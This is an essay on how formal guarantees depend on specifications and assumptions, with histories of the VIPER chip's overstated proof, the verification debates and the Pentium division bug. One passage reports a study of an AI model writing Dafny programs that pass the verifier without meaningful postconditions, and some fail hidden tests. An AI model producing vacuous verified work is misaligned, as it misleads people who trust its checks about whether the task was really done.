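# How overconfidence in formal guarantees can erode trust in rigorous safety methods

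## What does a formal guarantee say, and where can it come apart from reality?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers, cryptographic libraries and processor designs, mostly where a fault would be very expensive or dangerous. The proof gives a formal guarantee that holds only under stated conditions. Overconfidence starts when someone leaves out those conditions. If a company advertises a product as proven correct and the product fails, buyers may doubt the mathematics as well as the advertisement, though whether they do is an empirical question.

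Most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Tests can therefore reveal bugs but typically can't show that none remain, as *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) notes. Proof is attractive because it covers every input. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, and a very small program is enough to illustrate how much the guarantee depends on that specification.

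### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The programmer specifies that, for every input, no number in the output is larger than the next one. Now consider the following routine.

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

A routine that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies, for every input, a specification that requires only ordered output, because an empty list has no neighbours that could be out of order. The routine is useless, even though the proof that it meets the specification takes one line and contains no mistake.

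The computer scientist John Regehr, in the essay *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, lists this among the famous examples of a faulty specification. To repair it, the programmer has to tie the output to the input. A tempting first attempt is to require that every number in the input also appear in the output, and the other way round. That rules out the empty list (except where the input is empty too). It is still slightly too weak, as F*'s *Case Study* on quicksort, from the documentation of a programming language built for verification, points out: when a list has repeated elements, [2, 1, 2] can come back as [1, 2] with one of the 2s gone. What works is to require a permutation, that is, the same numbers, each occurring the same number of times, in any order:

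*For every list x, sort(x) is in order, and sort(x) is a permutation of x.*

Together these two conditions determine the answer, because a given collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. They don't specify other things, such as how long the routine takes. Under one traditional definition of correctness that Regehr mentions, a program only has to give the right result if it finishes, so a sort that runs forever would count as correct.

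*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) sets out the usual terms. A precondition defines which inputs are valid, and a postcondition defines which outputs are correct for each valid input. The two conditions together form the sorting routine's postcondition. The routine accepts any list of numbers, so its precondition excludes none of them.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming tasks by way of Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one standard set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but proved nothing general about the answers. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a separately defined specification. The prompt explains much of this, since its worked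 example had no postcondition either, and a program without one may still be correct. A second experiment, closer to the sorting problem, used the researchers' own pipeline, which forced every program to tie its proof to such a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is the most obvious explanation, though a bad test or a faulty translation step could produce the same result.

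### If the assumptions hold

Every formal guarantee has the same general form:

*If assumptions A hold, then model M satisfies specification S.*

For the sorting routine, S is the pair of conditions above. M is a mathematical description of the code, perhaps one in which numbers can grow without limit. A is the set of assumptions, which are conditions the proof takes for granted. If one is false, the conclusion may not hold. A might include the assumption that the computer has enough memory, or that no other program alters the list during the sort.

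Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what security proofs deliver, stress that the proof is a deduction about M, so no real-world failure can refute it if it is sound. A claim about a physical computer is empirical, and observation can overturn it. If a failing memory chip flips a bit and the list comes out in the wrong order, the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes that computer.

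So the guarantee doesn't cover the state of the world, and someone has to check by other means that A holds where the system runs. It doesn't cover the user's intention either, though for a mathematical theorem this is often a modest problem. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) illustrates what checking involves with Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a long proof that is beyond most readers. A mathematician can write the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs and checking them by machine). Lean's kernel decides whether to accept the proof, so a person has to judge only whether the formal statement expresses the theorem as people understand it.

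Statements about software can be much harder to judge. One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about seL4 well enough to lecture on it. People also disagree about what some systems should do before anyone formalises it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), asks who gets to decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device. A formal specification lets others inspect that decision, but somebody still has to make it.

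A formal guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof to carry over to the running system, such as the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually candid list of these dependencies. The proof covers the program's C code. On some processors it also covers the binary code that the chip executes, so users don't have to trust the compiler. It assumes that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that no attached device overwrites the system's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover leaks through timing. Every verified system has a boundary between the proved parts and the parts that users trust without proof, which Kobeissi (2026) calls the verification boundary in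 *Verification Theatre*.

### Proofs, certificates and risk models

People use the language of guarantees for at least four different things, and they support quite different conclusions.

A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence available that S follows from A for the model M. De Moura describes the ideal proof-checking kernel as a few thousand lines long, small enough to audit completely, and cross-checked by independent versions in other languages. A kernel may still contain a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. The proof may also be vacuous, meaning that its assumptions can never all be true. For example, anything follows from the assumption that a list is empty and also has three elements, so even a perfect kernel will correctly accept the proof. Neither a kernel nor anything else inside the mathematics can show that A is true of the world or that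 S is what the user wanted.

A hand-checked proof has the same form, but it is checked by human readers instead of the kernel, and their attention is limited. No researcher can verify every result, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a bottleneck of trust in mathematics. Good estimates of the error rate in published proofs are hard to find. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had flaws, largely from rounding and copying, but this is only weak evidence about proofs. Unlike the kernel, human readers may also notice that a theorem is irrelevant.

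Certification is an organization's formal finding that a product or its development met a standard, and it need not involve any proof. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, vendors make claims about their products and laboratories evaluate whether the products meet them, according to Common Criteria India. The levels published by Common Criteria run from EAL1, "functionally tested", through EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". Only the top level calls for full formal verification, and its title refers to verifying the design. A certificate is good evidence that outsiders examined a real product by a set procedure, which no theorem provides. But it cannot show that the product has no flaws, and the claims the laboratory examines are the vendor's own.

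A quantitative risk model yields a number, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. It allows for failure, which makes it look more modest than a proof, but the number is conditional too. Ord and colleagues write the relation as follows, where X is the catastrophe:

*P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)*

A report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The flaw may lie in the background theory, in the model built from it, or in the calculation. These estimates are crude,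 but they don't need to be accurate to show that when a stated risk is tiny, the reliability of the argument matters more than the number it produced.

### Five kinds of gap

A gap is a place where a guarantee and reality come apart. There are five kinds, and the examples here are invented.

- **A wrong specification.** The property in the proof differs from the one people need. *A lift controller provably never moves with its doors open, because it never moves.*
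- **A false assumption.** A condition that the proof takes for granted does not hold in use. *A drug pump provably gives the right dose if its sensor reports every second, and on the ward the sensor drops out for a minute.*
- **An unproved part.** Something beyond the verification boundary is defective. *A bank's verified code computes the interest correctly, and an unverified display routine puts the decimal point in the wrong place.*
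- **A faulty proof or checker.** The conclusion does not follow, and the reader or the kernel missed it. *A soundness bug lets through a "proof" that two trains can never occupy the same track.*
- **An overstated claim.** A public statement goes further than the proof, model or certificate supports, which makes it an overclaim. *A lock's software provably rejects wrong codes, and the box reads "unbreakable".*

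The second and third kinds of gap overlap, because leaving a component unproved means assuming that it works. A workable way to separate them is by what needs repair. The gap is an unproved part if a piece of the system itself, such as the code, compiler, or chip, has a defect. It is a false assumption if every piece works as designed but the surroundings differ from what the designers expected. Some failures will still fall under both.

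Risk models can fail in the same ways as formal guarantees. An inadequate theory or model amounts to a false assumption, and an arithmetic error amounts to a faulty proof. An analyst can also correctly calculate the probability of the wrong event, which amounts to a wrong specification.

### Adding up the chances

The first four gaps are technical. The desired property holds in use if the specification is right, the assumptions are true, the unproved parts work and the proof is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states a theorem of probability logic that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The chance that the property fails is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each of these four conditions fails.

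Say a reviewer of some verified braking software puts the chance of a wrong specification at 2%, of a false assumption at 3%, of a defect in the unproved parts at 1%, and of a faulty checker at 0.01%. Then

*P(the property fails in use) ≤ 2% + 3% + 1% + 0.01% = 6.01%*

The bound holds whether or not the four assumptions are independent. If they are, the chance that at least one fails is about 5.9%, so adding their individual failure probabilities overestimates it only slightly. The real risk may be lower still, since a false assumption does not always cause harm.

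If the team spent a year making the checker perfect, the bound would fall from 6.01% to 6%. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would instead lower it to 4.51%. seL4's own page similarly advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions, which it describes as much more likely to cause trouble. Long lists of assumptions deserve particular suspicion, because twelve assumptions with 0.25% doubt each already add up to the 3%.

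Nobody knows these percentages. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building structured arguments that a system is safe, uses the same kind of addition, with assessors summing the significance of the separate doubts about a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied that method and reported that practitioners significantly doubt it can give reliable absolute figures, but still found comparisons useful. The braking example needs only a comparison, because the checker would still be the smallest item on the list even if its figure were ten times too low.

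### What people take a proof to mean

Overstating a guarantee in advertising changes how many people rely on the brakes and how surprised they are if the brakes fail. It doesn't change the chance of failure, so the overstated claim does not appear in the sum. Tracing its effect requires distinguishing what the proof establishes, what its makers or sellers claim for it, and what other people come to believe.

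What a proof guarantees can differ from what people think it guarantees, even when its makers are careful. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish security against the attacks that actually occur over some period, security against all possible attacks, and security against attackers with specified powers. A proof can establish only the third, and only relative to its model. They argue that non-experts who hear "proved secure" tend to understand it as security against all possible attacks. In February 2018 they found that Google recorded over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free". Search counts are rough, and some of those pages may have been denying the claim. But at the time, the second result for "seL4 proofs" was the project's own page explaining why the proofs don't guarantee this. Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions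 to the fine print in an insurance policy, which few people read even though it is available to everyone.

Part of the problem may be specific to proof. People don't expect ordinary tests to catch every error, so they are content when tests catch some. *Formal Methods can't fix everything and that's okay* (2023), from the newsletter Computer Things, suggests that formal methods are hurt by their reputation for catching everything, because it makes engineers reluctant to use them for only part of a system. If so, a failure anywhere in a product could reduce public confidence in proof, even if the part that failed was never verified. Finding out how the Pentium division bug affected confidence in proof would require evidence about what people believed, which the theorems can't provide.

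## What happened when a microprocessor was sold as proven correct?

In the late 1980s, British companies advertised a microprocessor called VIPER as the first on the market with a proof that it met its specification. Engineers at the Ministry of Defence had designed it for equipment in which a computer error could kill someone. Experts who examined the proof found it unfinished, and this, rather than a notorious design fault like the Pentium's later one, was the trouble with VIPER. People also disagreed about what should count as a proof, which computer scientists had already been arguing about for a decade, mostly over software.

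### Who has to believe a proof?

Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had called programming an exact science. In remarks quoted on the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, he said that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal everything the program would do.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought this rested on a mistaken view of mathematics. They started from the premise that a written proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. By one estimate, mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and some turned out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory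 results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake.

Their next premise was that people come to believe a theorem because of what other mathematicians do with it. A mathematician explains the idea at a blackboard and, if colleagues find it plausible, writes it up. Referees read it. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. If the theorem holds up through enough of this, people come to accept it as true.

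The argument depends most on the premise that nobody will ever do this for the verification of a program. Verifications are long and shallow. Even a small program can need dozens of pages, and those pages contain no ideas that a reader would want to reuse. So nobody reads them, and no community forms to catch errors.

De Millo and his colleagues considered two ways out. The first was to have a machine do the checking. They doubted that anyone could fully automate it, and said that a programmer who got the message "VERIFIED" would still not know how reliable the program was, or what it would do outside its limits. They also thought the message might do harm through what they called the Titanic effect: designers who are sure a structure is right tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. Their example was Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, whose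 designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. Euclid shows how overconfidence in a guarantee can shape a design, though De Millo and his colleagues reported no actual Euclid disaster.

The other proposed solution was to build big proofs from small ones. They agreed that people read and enjoy proofs about small algorithms, but denied that commercial software consists of small algorithms. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications changed daily or hourly, and altering a single line could wreck a program, so a proof about one version might be worthless for the next. They concluded that program verification was bound to fail, and that programmers should aim for reliability, as engineers do, rather than perfection.

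Many readers were delighted. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were among those who wrote to congratulate the journal. Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a large firm, said the article had shown him why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his programs. This is only one letter, but it shows a manager losing interest in verification because of an argument rather than a failure.

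Leslie Lamport, in a letter printed with those of Pomerantz and Glazer, replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a vote can't settle which. He compared an unverified program to a conjecture. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, sent a list of seventeen responses. He conceded that no proof can establish what users want, but denied that a small change ruins a proof. A proof about a subroutine depends on what must be true when it starts and what it guarantees when it ends, so if those stay the same, the proof still stands and the rest of the system can still rely on it. He also pointed out that people trust the compiler instead of reading the machine code it produces.

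Maurer added a story to show that verifiers do get excited about proofs. He had left a colleague's office and was a mile down the interstate when he saw why a sorting program must always stop, and he turned back to tell the colleague. De Millo and colleagues replied that the story supported their own argument. The program was interesting and eleven lines long, and they doubted he would have turned back for a report writer in an accounting package. They also reasonably asked for evidence that an imperfect proof raises confidence more than ordinary testing does, since so far they had seen only testimonials from the verifiers.

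"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) was mostly right that people would not read verification proofs, but wrong about what followed. Hardly anyone reads the individual steps of a large machine-checked proof, but a small, auditable kernel can check them. seL4 is also a counterexample to the paper's claim that verifying any system fit for real-world work was basically impossible. The paper's argument still applies to specifications, because no kernel can check whether a specification is right. If Benjamin Pierce needed a week to understand seL4's main theorem, few of seL4's users will have understood it. Lamport later wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that the paper set a reasonable engineering approach against a version of verification that only the most naive advocates held, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

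### Can a proof reach a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Program verification* (1988), he accepted that algorithms are proper subjects for deduction, because they are logical structures, but denied that programs are, because a program has effects in a physical machine. He gave little weight to the social argument. He thought that mathematicians mostly publish sketches of proofs, and that discussion among colleagues only helps to decide which sketches correspond to genuine proofs.

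Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), gives a three-step summary that three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had drawn up. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, and impossible for programs, which a machine can.
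3. Trying to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore gains little and may lose a lot.

Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the stated purpose was understood to be the view of verification's advocates, not his own. To support the claim about programs, he argued that a computer is a complicated causal system. He said people can learn how such a system behaves only by observing it, and observation never gives the certainty of deduction.

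The replies were angry, and one letter accused the editor of irresponsibility for printing the article. Bevier, Smith and Young gave a better answer, giving up the goal of certainty and saying that verifiers wanted highly accurate predictions, as physicists do. A physical logic gate does not always behave like the Boolean function that describes it, but it comes close enough for the function to be useful. If that small difference ruled out mathematics, it would rule out physics too. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both the verifiers, for overselling their work, and Fetzer, for misunderstanding what kind of evidence a proof supplies.

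Barwise, a logician, noticed that these defenders had quietly abandoned Hoare's position, and thought they had given up too much. He considered a proof of correctness to be applied mathematics. It is about a model, and it applies to a machine to the extent that the model fits. He called forgetting the difference between the model and the machine the Fallacy of Identification. But he saw no reason to think that models fit computers worse than they fit anything else described with mathematics. They often fit better, since people built the computers and know how they work.

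Peter Ladkin gives a very short refutation of Fetzer in the mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019). Every program, including one running on a real machine, meets a specification that is logically true whatever happens, and the proof takes one step. Verification is therefore not strictly impossible. This establishes the logical point but little else, because a specification that requires nothing is even less useful than the one that an empty list satisfies.

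Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants at Cambridge, gave a fuller reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He points out that physicists since Newton have proved theorems about models of the real world, and that those theorems make very good predictions without ever being certain. Programmers also routinely work with simplified models of their machines. He argues that Fetzer's objection succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team, for example, still tests the code its proofs assume is correct, the system's speed, and whether the interface is what people intended.

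This seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone had made the claim that Fetzer attacked. Hoare had not quite made it, because he wrote that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which allows for broken parts. People selling VIPER were less careful. Paulson contrasts Fetzer with his own colleague Avra Cohn, who a year later published what he considers a well-argued critique of extravagant claims about verification. She could draw on the case of VIPER, having done much of the proving for it herself.

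### Four descriptions of one chip

Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, a Ministry of Defence research station, designed VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The ministry worried that computer errors had already killed people and would kill more. Ordinary microprocessors had imprecise specifications, and two chips with the same part number could behave differently. The team wanted a chip whose behaviour people could know completely, so they kept it very simple. It had few instructions and no interrupts, the signals that let outside devices break into a processor's work, and it stopped if it detected an error.

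NASA, which was collaborating with Britain on aerospace research, paid a Texas company called Computational Logic to review the work. The review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), describes four levels of specification, from the most abstract to the most concrete.

The top level is a single mathematical function that takes the contents of the registers and memory and returns what they should contain after one instruction. The major-state level breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading from memory. The block level describes the main parts of the chip, including the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit, which does the calculating. The gate level is the circuit itself, which the manufacturers Marconi and Plessey worked out from the block-level design.

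Proving the chip's design correct meant proving that each description of it, from the gates up, agreed with the one above. The overall proof was only as strong as the weakest of these steps. Brock and Hunt found the following about them.

| Link | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | Proof by hand at Malvern | Invalid, because the major-state description contained errors |
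| Top level to major-state level, corrected | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Complete, but not part of the final argument for the chip |
| Top level to block level | Cohn's analysis with a proof assistant | Unfinished |
| Block level in logic to block level in a simulation language | Translation by hand | Informal |
| Block level to gate level | Simulation | No proof that the tests covered every case |

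Cohn did the one finished proof in HOL, a proof assistant developed at Cambridge. It took her six months and more than a million elementary inferences. While proving the link, she found that Malvern's major-state description was wrong. When it checked for illegal instructions, for example, it looked at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips didn't have this error because nobody had built them from that description.

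That is a good argument for checking proofs by machine, but the theorem covered less than its size suggests. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), explains that the same expression stood for the arithmetic-logic unit in both descriptions, so the proof did not depend on what the unit did. It showed that the phases of each instruction followed one another correctly, which could be true even of a processor that was unable to add.

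The block level does include arithmetic. Its designers had supplied it partly as formulas and partly as drawings, so Cohn first had to write a complete formal description, which took some guesswork. In her first attempt she accidentally swapped the names of two lines. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty version and later discovered the mistake by chance. She then used several million inferences to work out what the block-level machine does for each type of instruction. She never proved that these results agree with the top level, because money was limited, HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits, and some of the comparisons needed a designer's knowledge of the chip. The Malvern team read through her results and found no obvious errors.

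### Simulating every case without simulating every case

To check the gates against the blocks, the Malvern team relied on a method they called intelligent exhaustion. Simulating a circuit on every possible input is as good as a proof, but the number of possible inputs doubles with each extra input wire. The team reduced the work by using "don't care" values. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so once one input is 0, the engineer can leave the others undetermined and cover many cases in a single run. For an AND gate with eight inputs, nine runs cover all 256 input combinations.

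The method is sound if the runs together cover every case. The team used over 6,000 patterns for VIPER and found errors that they thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But according to Brock and Hunt, the team never proved that the patterns covered every case.

Arithmetic was also a problem, because nearly every input to an addition matters. The number of patterns needed to check the final carry of an adder grows roughly as 2<sup>n+2</sup>, where n is the number of bits, so a 4-bit adder needs about 64 and a 32-bit adder about 17 billion. The team therefore split the arithmetic-logic unit into eight 4-bit slices and checked the slices. They relied on ordinary engineering arguments to conclude that the slices, wired together, made a correct 32-bit unit.

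John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, agreed in his foreword to the NASA report that intelligent exhaustion depended too much on human diligence. By then his team had replaced it with a tool called NODEN. In August 1989 they used NODEN to repeat the low-level checks on a newer version, VIPER 1A, and confirmed the design, apart from some comparators with too many inputs for the tool to analyse. This was a real improvement, but it came after the advertisements and did not complete Cohn's unfinished link to the top level.

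### Addition, and ways to stop

Even if every link had been finished, the proof would have shown only that the gates agree with the top-level specification. Brock and Hunt found that the specification itself left out important things, and they give addition as their example.

The top-level definition takes two 32-bit words, lengthens each to 33 bits, adds them as whole numbers and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. It doesn't define which number a word stands for. A word of 32 ones stands for −1 under two's complement, the usual convention for negative numbers, but it stands for 4,294,967,295 if the programmer is using only positive numbers. Adding 1 to it gives a word of 32 zeros, which is correct for −1 but badly wrong for 4,294,967,295, because the true sum doesn't fit in 32 bits.

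The chip is supposed to stop when an addition overflows in this way, so it matters which convention applies. The informal description of VIPER implies signed numbers, but the formal one never mentions them. A programmer might want to prove something very basic:

*If the words a and b stand for the integers A and B, and adding them does not signal an overflow, then the result stands for A + B.*

The top-level specification isn't enough to prove this, because it doesn't define the integer that a word represents and has no theorem about when the overflow signal should appear. Brock and Hunt add that the specification isn't wrong. It just contains too little to support proofs about programs that do arithmetic, as most programs do.

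The other omission, inputs from outside the processor, is more surprising in a chip for safety-critical work. VIPER was supposed to stop if it met an illegal instruction, if an unexpected overflow occurred or if the memory took too long to respond. The top-level specification includes a "stopped" flag, but without external inputs it cannot describe a memory timeout, an external reset or an error signal from another device. The proofs assume that none of these happens, so even a complete proof would have left out some of the behaviour that made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. Its designers knew this, but modelling a timeout requires some notion of time, and when they started they did not feel confident enough to go beyond a simple step-by-step description.

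Brock and Hunt repeatedly compare VIPER with the FM8502, a processor that their own company verified. Unlike VIPER's proofs, the FM8502's included theorems connecting the hardware's operations to ordinary integers. Brock and Hunt were judging a rival approach and may have been biased, but the gaps they describe are easy to check against the documents, and Cohn had already reported the most important ones.

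### What the advertisements claimed

In a December 1987 brochure quoted by Cohn, Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, claimed that VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn notes that the same sentence appeared on the registration form for a 1988 symposium at Malvern. An engineer at Cambridge Consultants wrote more specifically in an article that the gate-level design had been proven to meet the specification.

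The overclaim seems to have started close to the people who knew the work best, and the companies repeated it. Brock and Hunt quote much the same claim from a 1987 technical article by two of VIPER's designers, Cullyer and Pygott, who wrote that formal methods had been used to prove that the gate-level versions conform to the top level. The symposium was also held at the designers' own establishment.

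According to Cohn, manufacturers were already building the chips when she began work on the major-state level, and the chips were on sale before she started on the block level. She also thought the manufacturers had worked from different design documents than the verifiers. If so, an error in the descriptions she studied would probably not have reached the chips, and her proofs could do little to prevent errors in them.

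Nobody can prove anything about a piece of silicon, but she was willing to call the advertising claim of a proof that "the chip" conforms loose wording. She considered the claim about the gate level more serious. As far as she knew, nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level, so the claim could be called false, depending on what "proven" meant. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such statements to mean that the design could not fail.

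Two years later, Brock and Hunt also found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design to implement the top-level specification. Engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by simulating it extensively and checking it informally, but Brock and Hunt considered the claims of formal verification "unfounded" until someone filled the gaps. They thought the original approach could never have produced a complete proof, partly because it depended on a simulation language with no formal connection to the logic.

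Kershaw conceded in his foreword that the proof was incomplete in several areas related to computer arithmetic. He remained confident that the implementation was correct, based on informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. He also cited Fetzer and accepted that, in strictly mathematical terms, nobody is justified in claiming a "proof" of a physical device.

This last concession is true, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' complaint. Fetzer's argument is about silicon being physical, so it applies to every chip, including one with a perfect proof. Brock and Hunt were asking about the gate-level design, a mathematical object that could in principle be proven correct, and the VIPER team had no such proof. Better wording would have dealt with Fetzer's point, but fixing the problem Brock and Hunt found would have taken several more proofs.

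Cohn's advice was mainly about wording. She thought anyone who calls a system verified should state which descriptions the proof compares, which features they leave out and what the proof assumes about normal operation. Although she had done the proofs herself, she suspected that abstract design correctness still contributed fairly little to the safety of real systems, compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts. In very hazardous uses, she wrote, a chip verified only at an abstract level did not yet seem significantly safer than any other. She called this a guess outside her expertise and insisted that she was arguing for more research into verification.

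### Charter Technologies goes to court

Charter Technologies had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry and hoped to make money from it. In 1991 it sued the ministry, alleging among other things that VIPER's design had not been proved to implement its specification. Charter had claimed in its own brochure that this proof existed, and now argued that it too had been misled.

Hansard (1991), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked in May whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any injury or death caused by errors in VIPER's design, and what it had done about the reports from Cambridge. In June he asked about the ministry's announcements on the chip's reliability, its part in the market launch and its dealings with Charter. The minister, Kenneth Carlisle, replied that he had nothing to add to his earlier answer.

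The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who followed the dispute closely, concluded in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) that it revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". A court might have had to decide which meaning was right, but Charter became insolvent before the case could be heard, and the suit ended without a ruling, as MacKenzie recounts in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

*Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, a chain of explicit logical steps, from rigorous argument, which is what most mathematicians write. Logicians support the first and mathematicians the second, so each side could have cited respectable authorities. Cohn and the NASA reviewers used the logicians' standard, by which the advertisements were wrong. The ministry could have replied that hardly any published mathematics meets that standard either, which is close to what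 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in 1979.

But the mathematicians' standard would not have helped the ministry much. De Millo and his colleagues thought that an informal proof becomes credible when other people read it, attack it and use it. Outsiders could do very little of this for VIPER at the lowest level. Brock and Hunt report that the gate-level designs were proprietary, and that the team had published its simulation method but not the analyses it had made with it. The one hand proof that outsiders could examine turned out to be invalid. A generous judge might still have called the whole body of work a rigorous argument, but could hardly have said that the relevant experts had accepted it.

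### Sales, and the reputation of formal methods

No public sales figures for VIPER seem to exist, so it's difficult to tell whether the controversy hurt sales. Most of the surviving evidence concerns plans. In April 1988, a defence minister expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment delivered from the early 1990s onwards (Hansard, 1988). Cohn mentions an early use in controlling the release of weapons from tactical aircraft. Charter's insolvency suggests that business was poor, but a small company can fail for many reasons, and buyers may have avoided VIPER because it was slow and unusual or because it lacked software.

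There is a little more evidence about formal methods in general, and it doesn't suggest that trust collapsed. The Ministry of Defence was the institution most embarrassed by VIPER, yet on 5 April 1991, the year of the lawsuit, it issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which called for formal specification and proof in safety-critical defence software. The standard must have been in preparation well before the suit, so it doesn't show how officials reacted, but they could have dropped the requirement and did not. MacKenzie observed in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993) that customers were increasingly demanding mathematical proof for systems crucial to safety or security.

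Specialists also kept their faith in the method. Kershaw described plans for a faster successor, whose engineers would derive the gates from the specification by steps that preserve correctness. Brock and Hunt rejected the main claim made for VIPER, but wrote that they were optimistic about hardware verification and did not regard the project's shortcomings as a bad sign. They did, however, make their living from hardware verification. An exaggerated advertisement would be most likely to damage the trust of ordinary engineers and buyers, but it is much less clear how they felt.

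VIPER now has a fairly good reputation among verifiers. *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025) groups it with seL4 as a project in which people learned something with each property they proved, though neither could ever be 100% complete. On this view, Cohn's finished and unfinished proofs were both worth having. But a buyer in 1988 would have needed to know which one was finished, and the brochure mentioned only "a proof".

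## What did the Pentium division bug do to confidence in proof?

Unlike the companies that sold VIPER, Intel never advertised its Pentium processor as proven correct. It released the chip in 1993 and promoted its speed, especially at floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractional parts. In October 1994 a mathematician traced errors in his research to the chip, which sometimes divided wrongly, and within three months Intel had set aside $475 million to replace the flawed chips. No machine-checked proof had failed, because Intel had not formally verified the divider, and if anything engineers took the bug as an argument for such proofs.

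### How the Pentium divided

In long division, each step produces one digit of the answer and leaves a remainder for the next step. Intel's previous processor, the 486, did this in binary, one bit per step. For the Pentium, Intel chose a faster method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. It works in base 4, so each step produces two bits.

The usual digits in base 4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but SRT uses −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the procedure. The remainder p starts out as the number to be divided, and d is the divisor, both scaled to lie between 1 and 2. Each step picks a digit q and computes

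*new p = 4 × (p − q × d)*

The first digit counts as whole units, the next as quarters, the next as sixteenths and so on. Negative digits let the chip pick a digit that is slightly too big and correct it in the next step, much as 29 can be written as three tens and minus one. When p is between 4/3 and 5/3 of d, for example, the chip can use either 1 or 2.

But the slack is limited, because the remaining digits can contribute at most an endless run of 2s, and 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … comes to 8/3. If p ever goes above 8/3 of d (or below −8/3 of d), the chip can't recover the right answer. When two digits are valid, SRT can use either, but Edelman calls it a popular misconception that it can recover from an invalid one.

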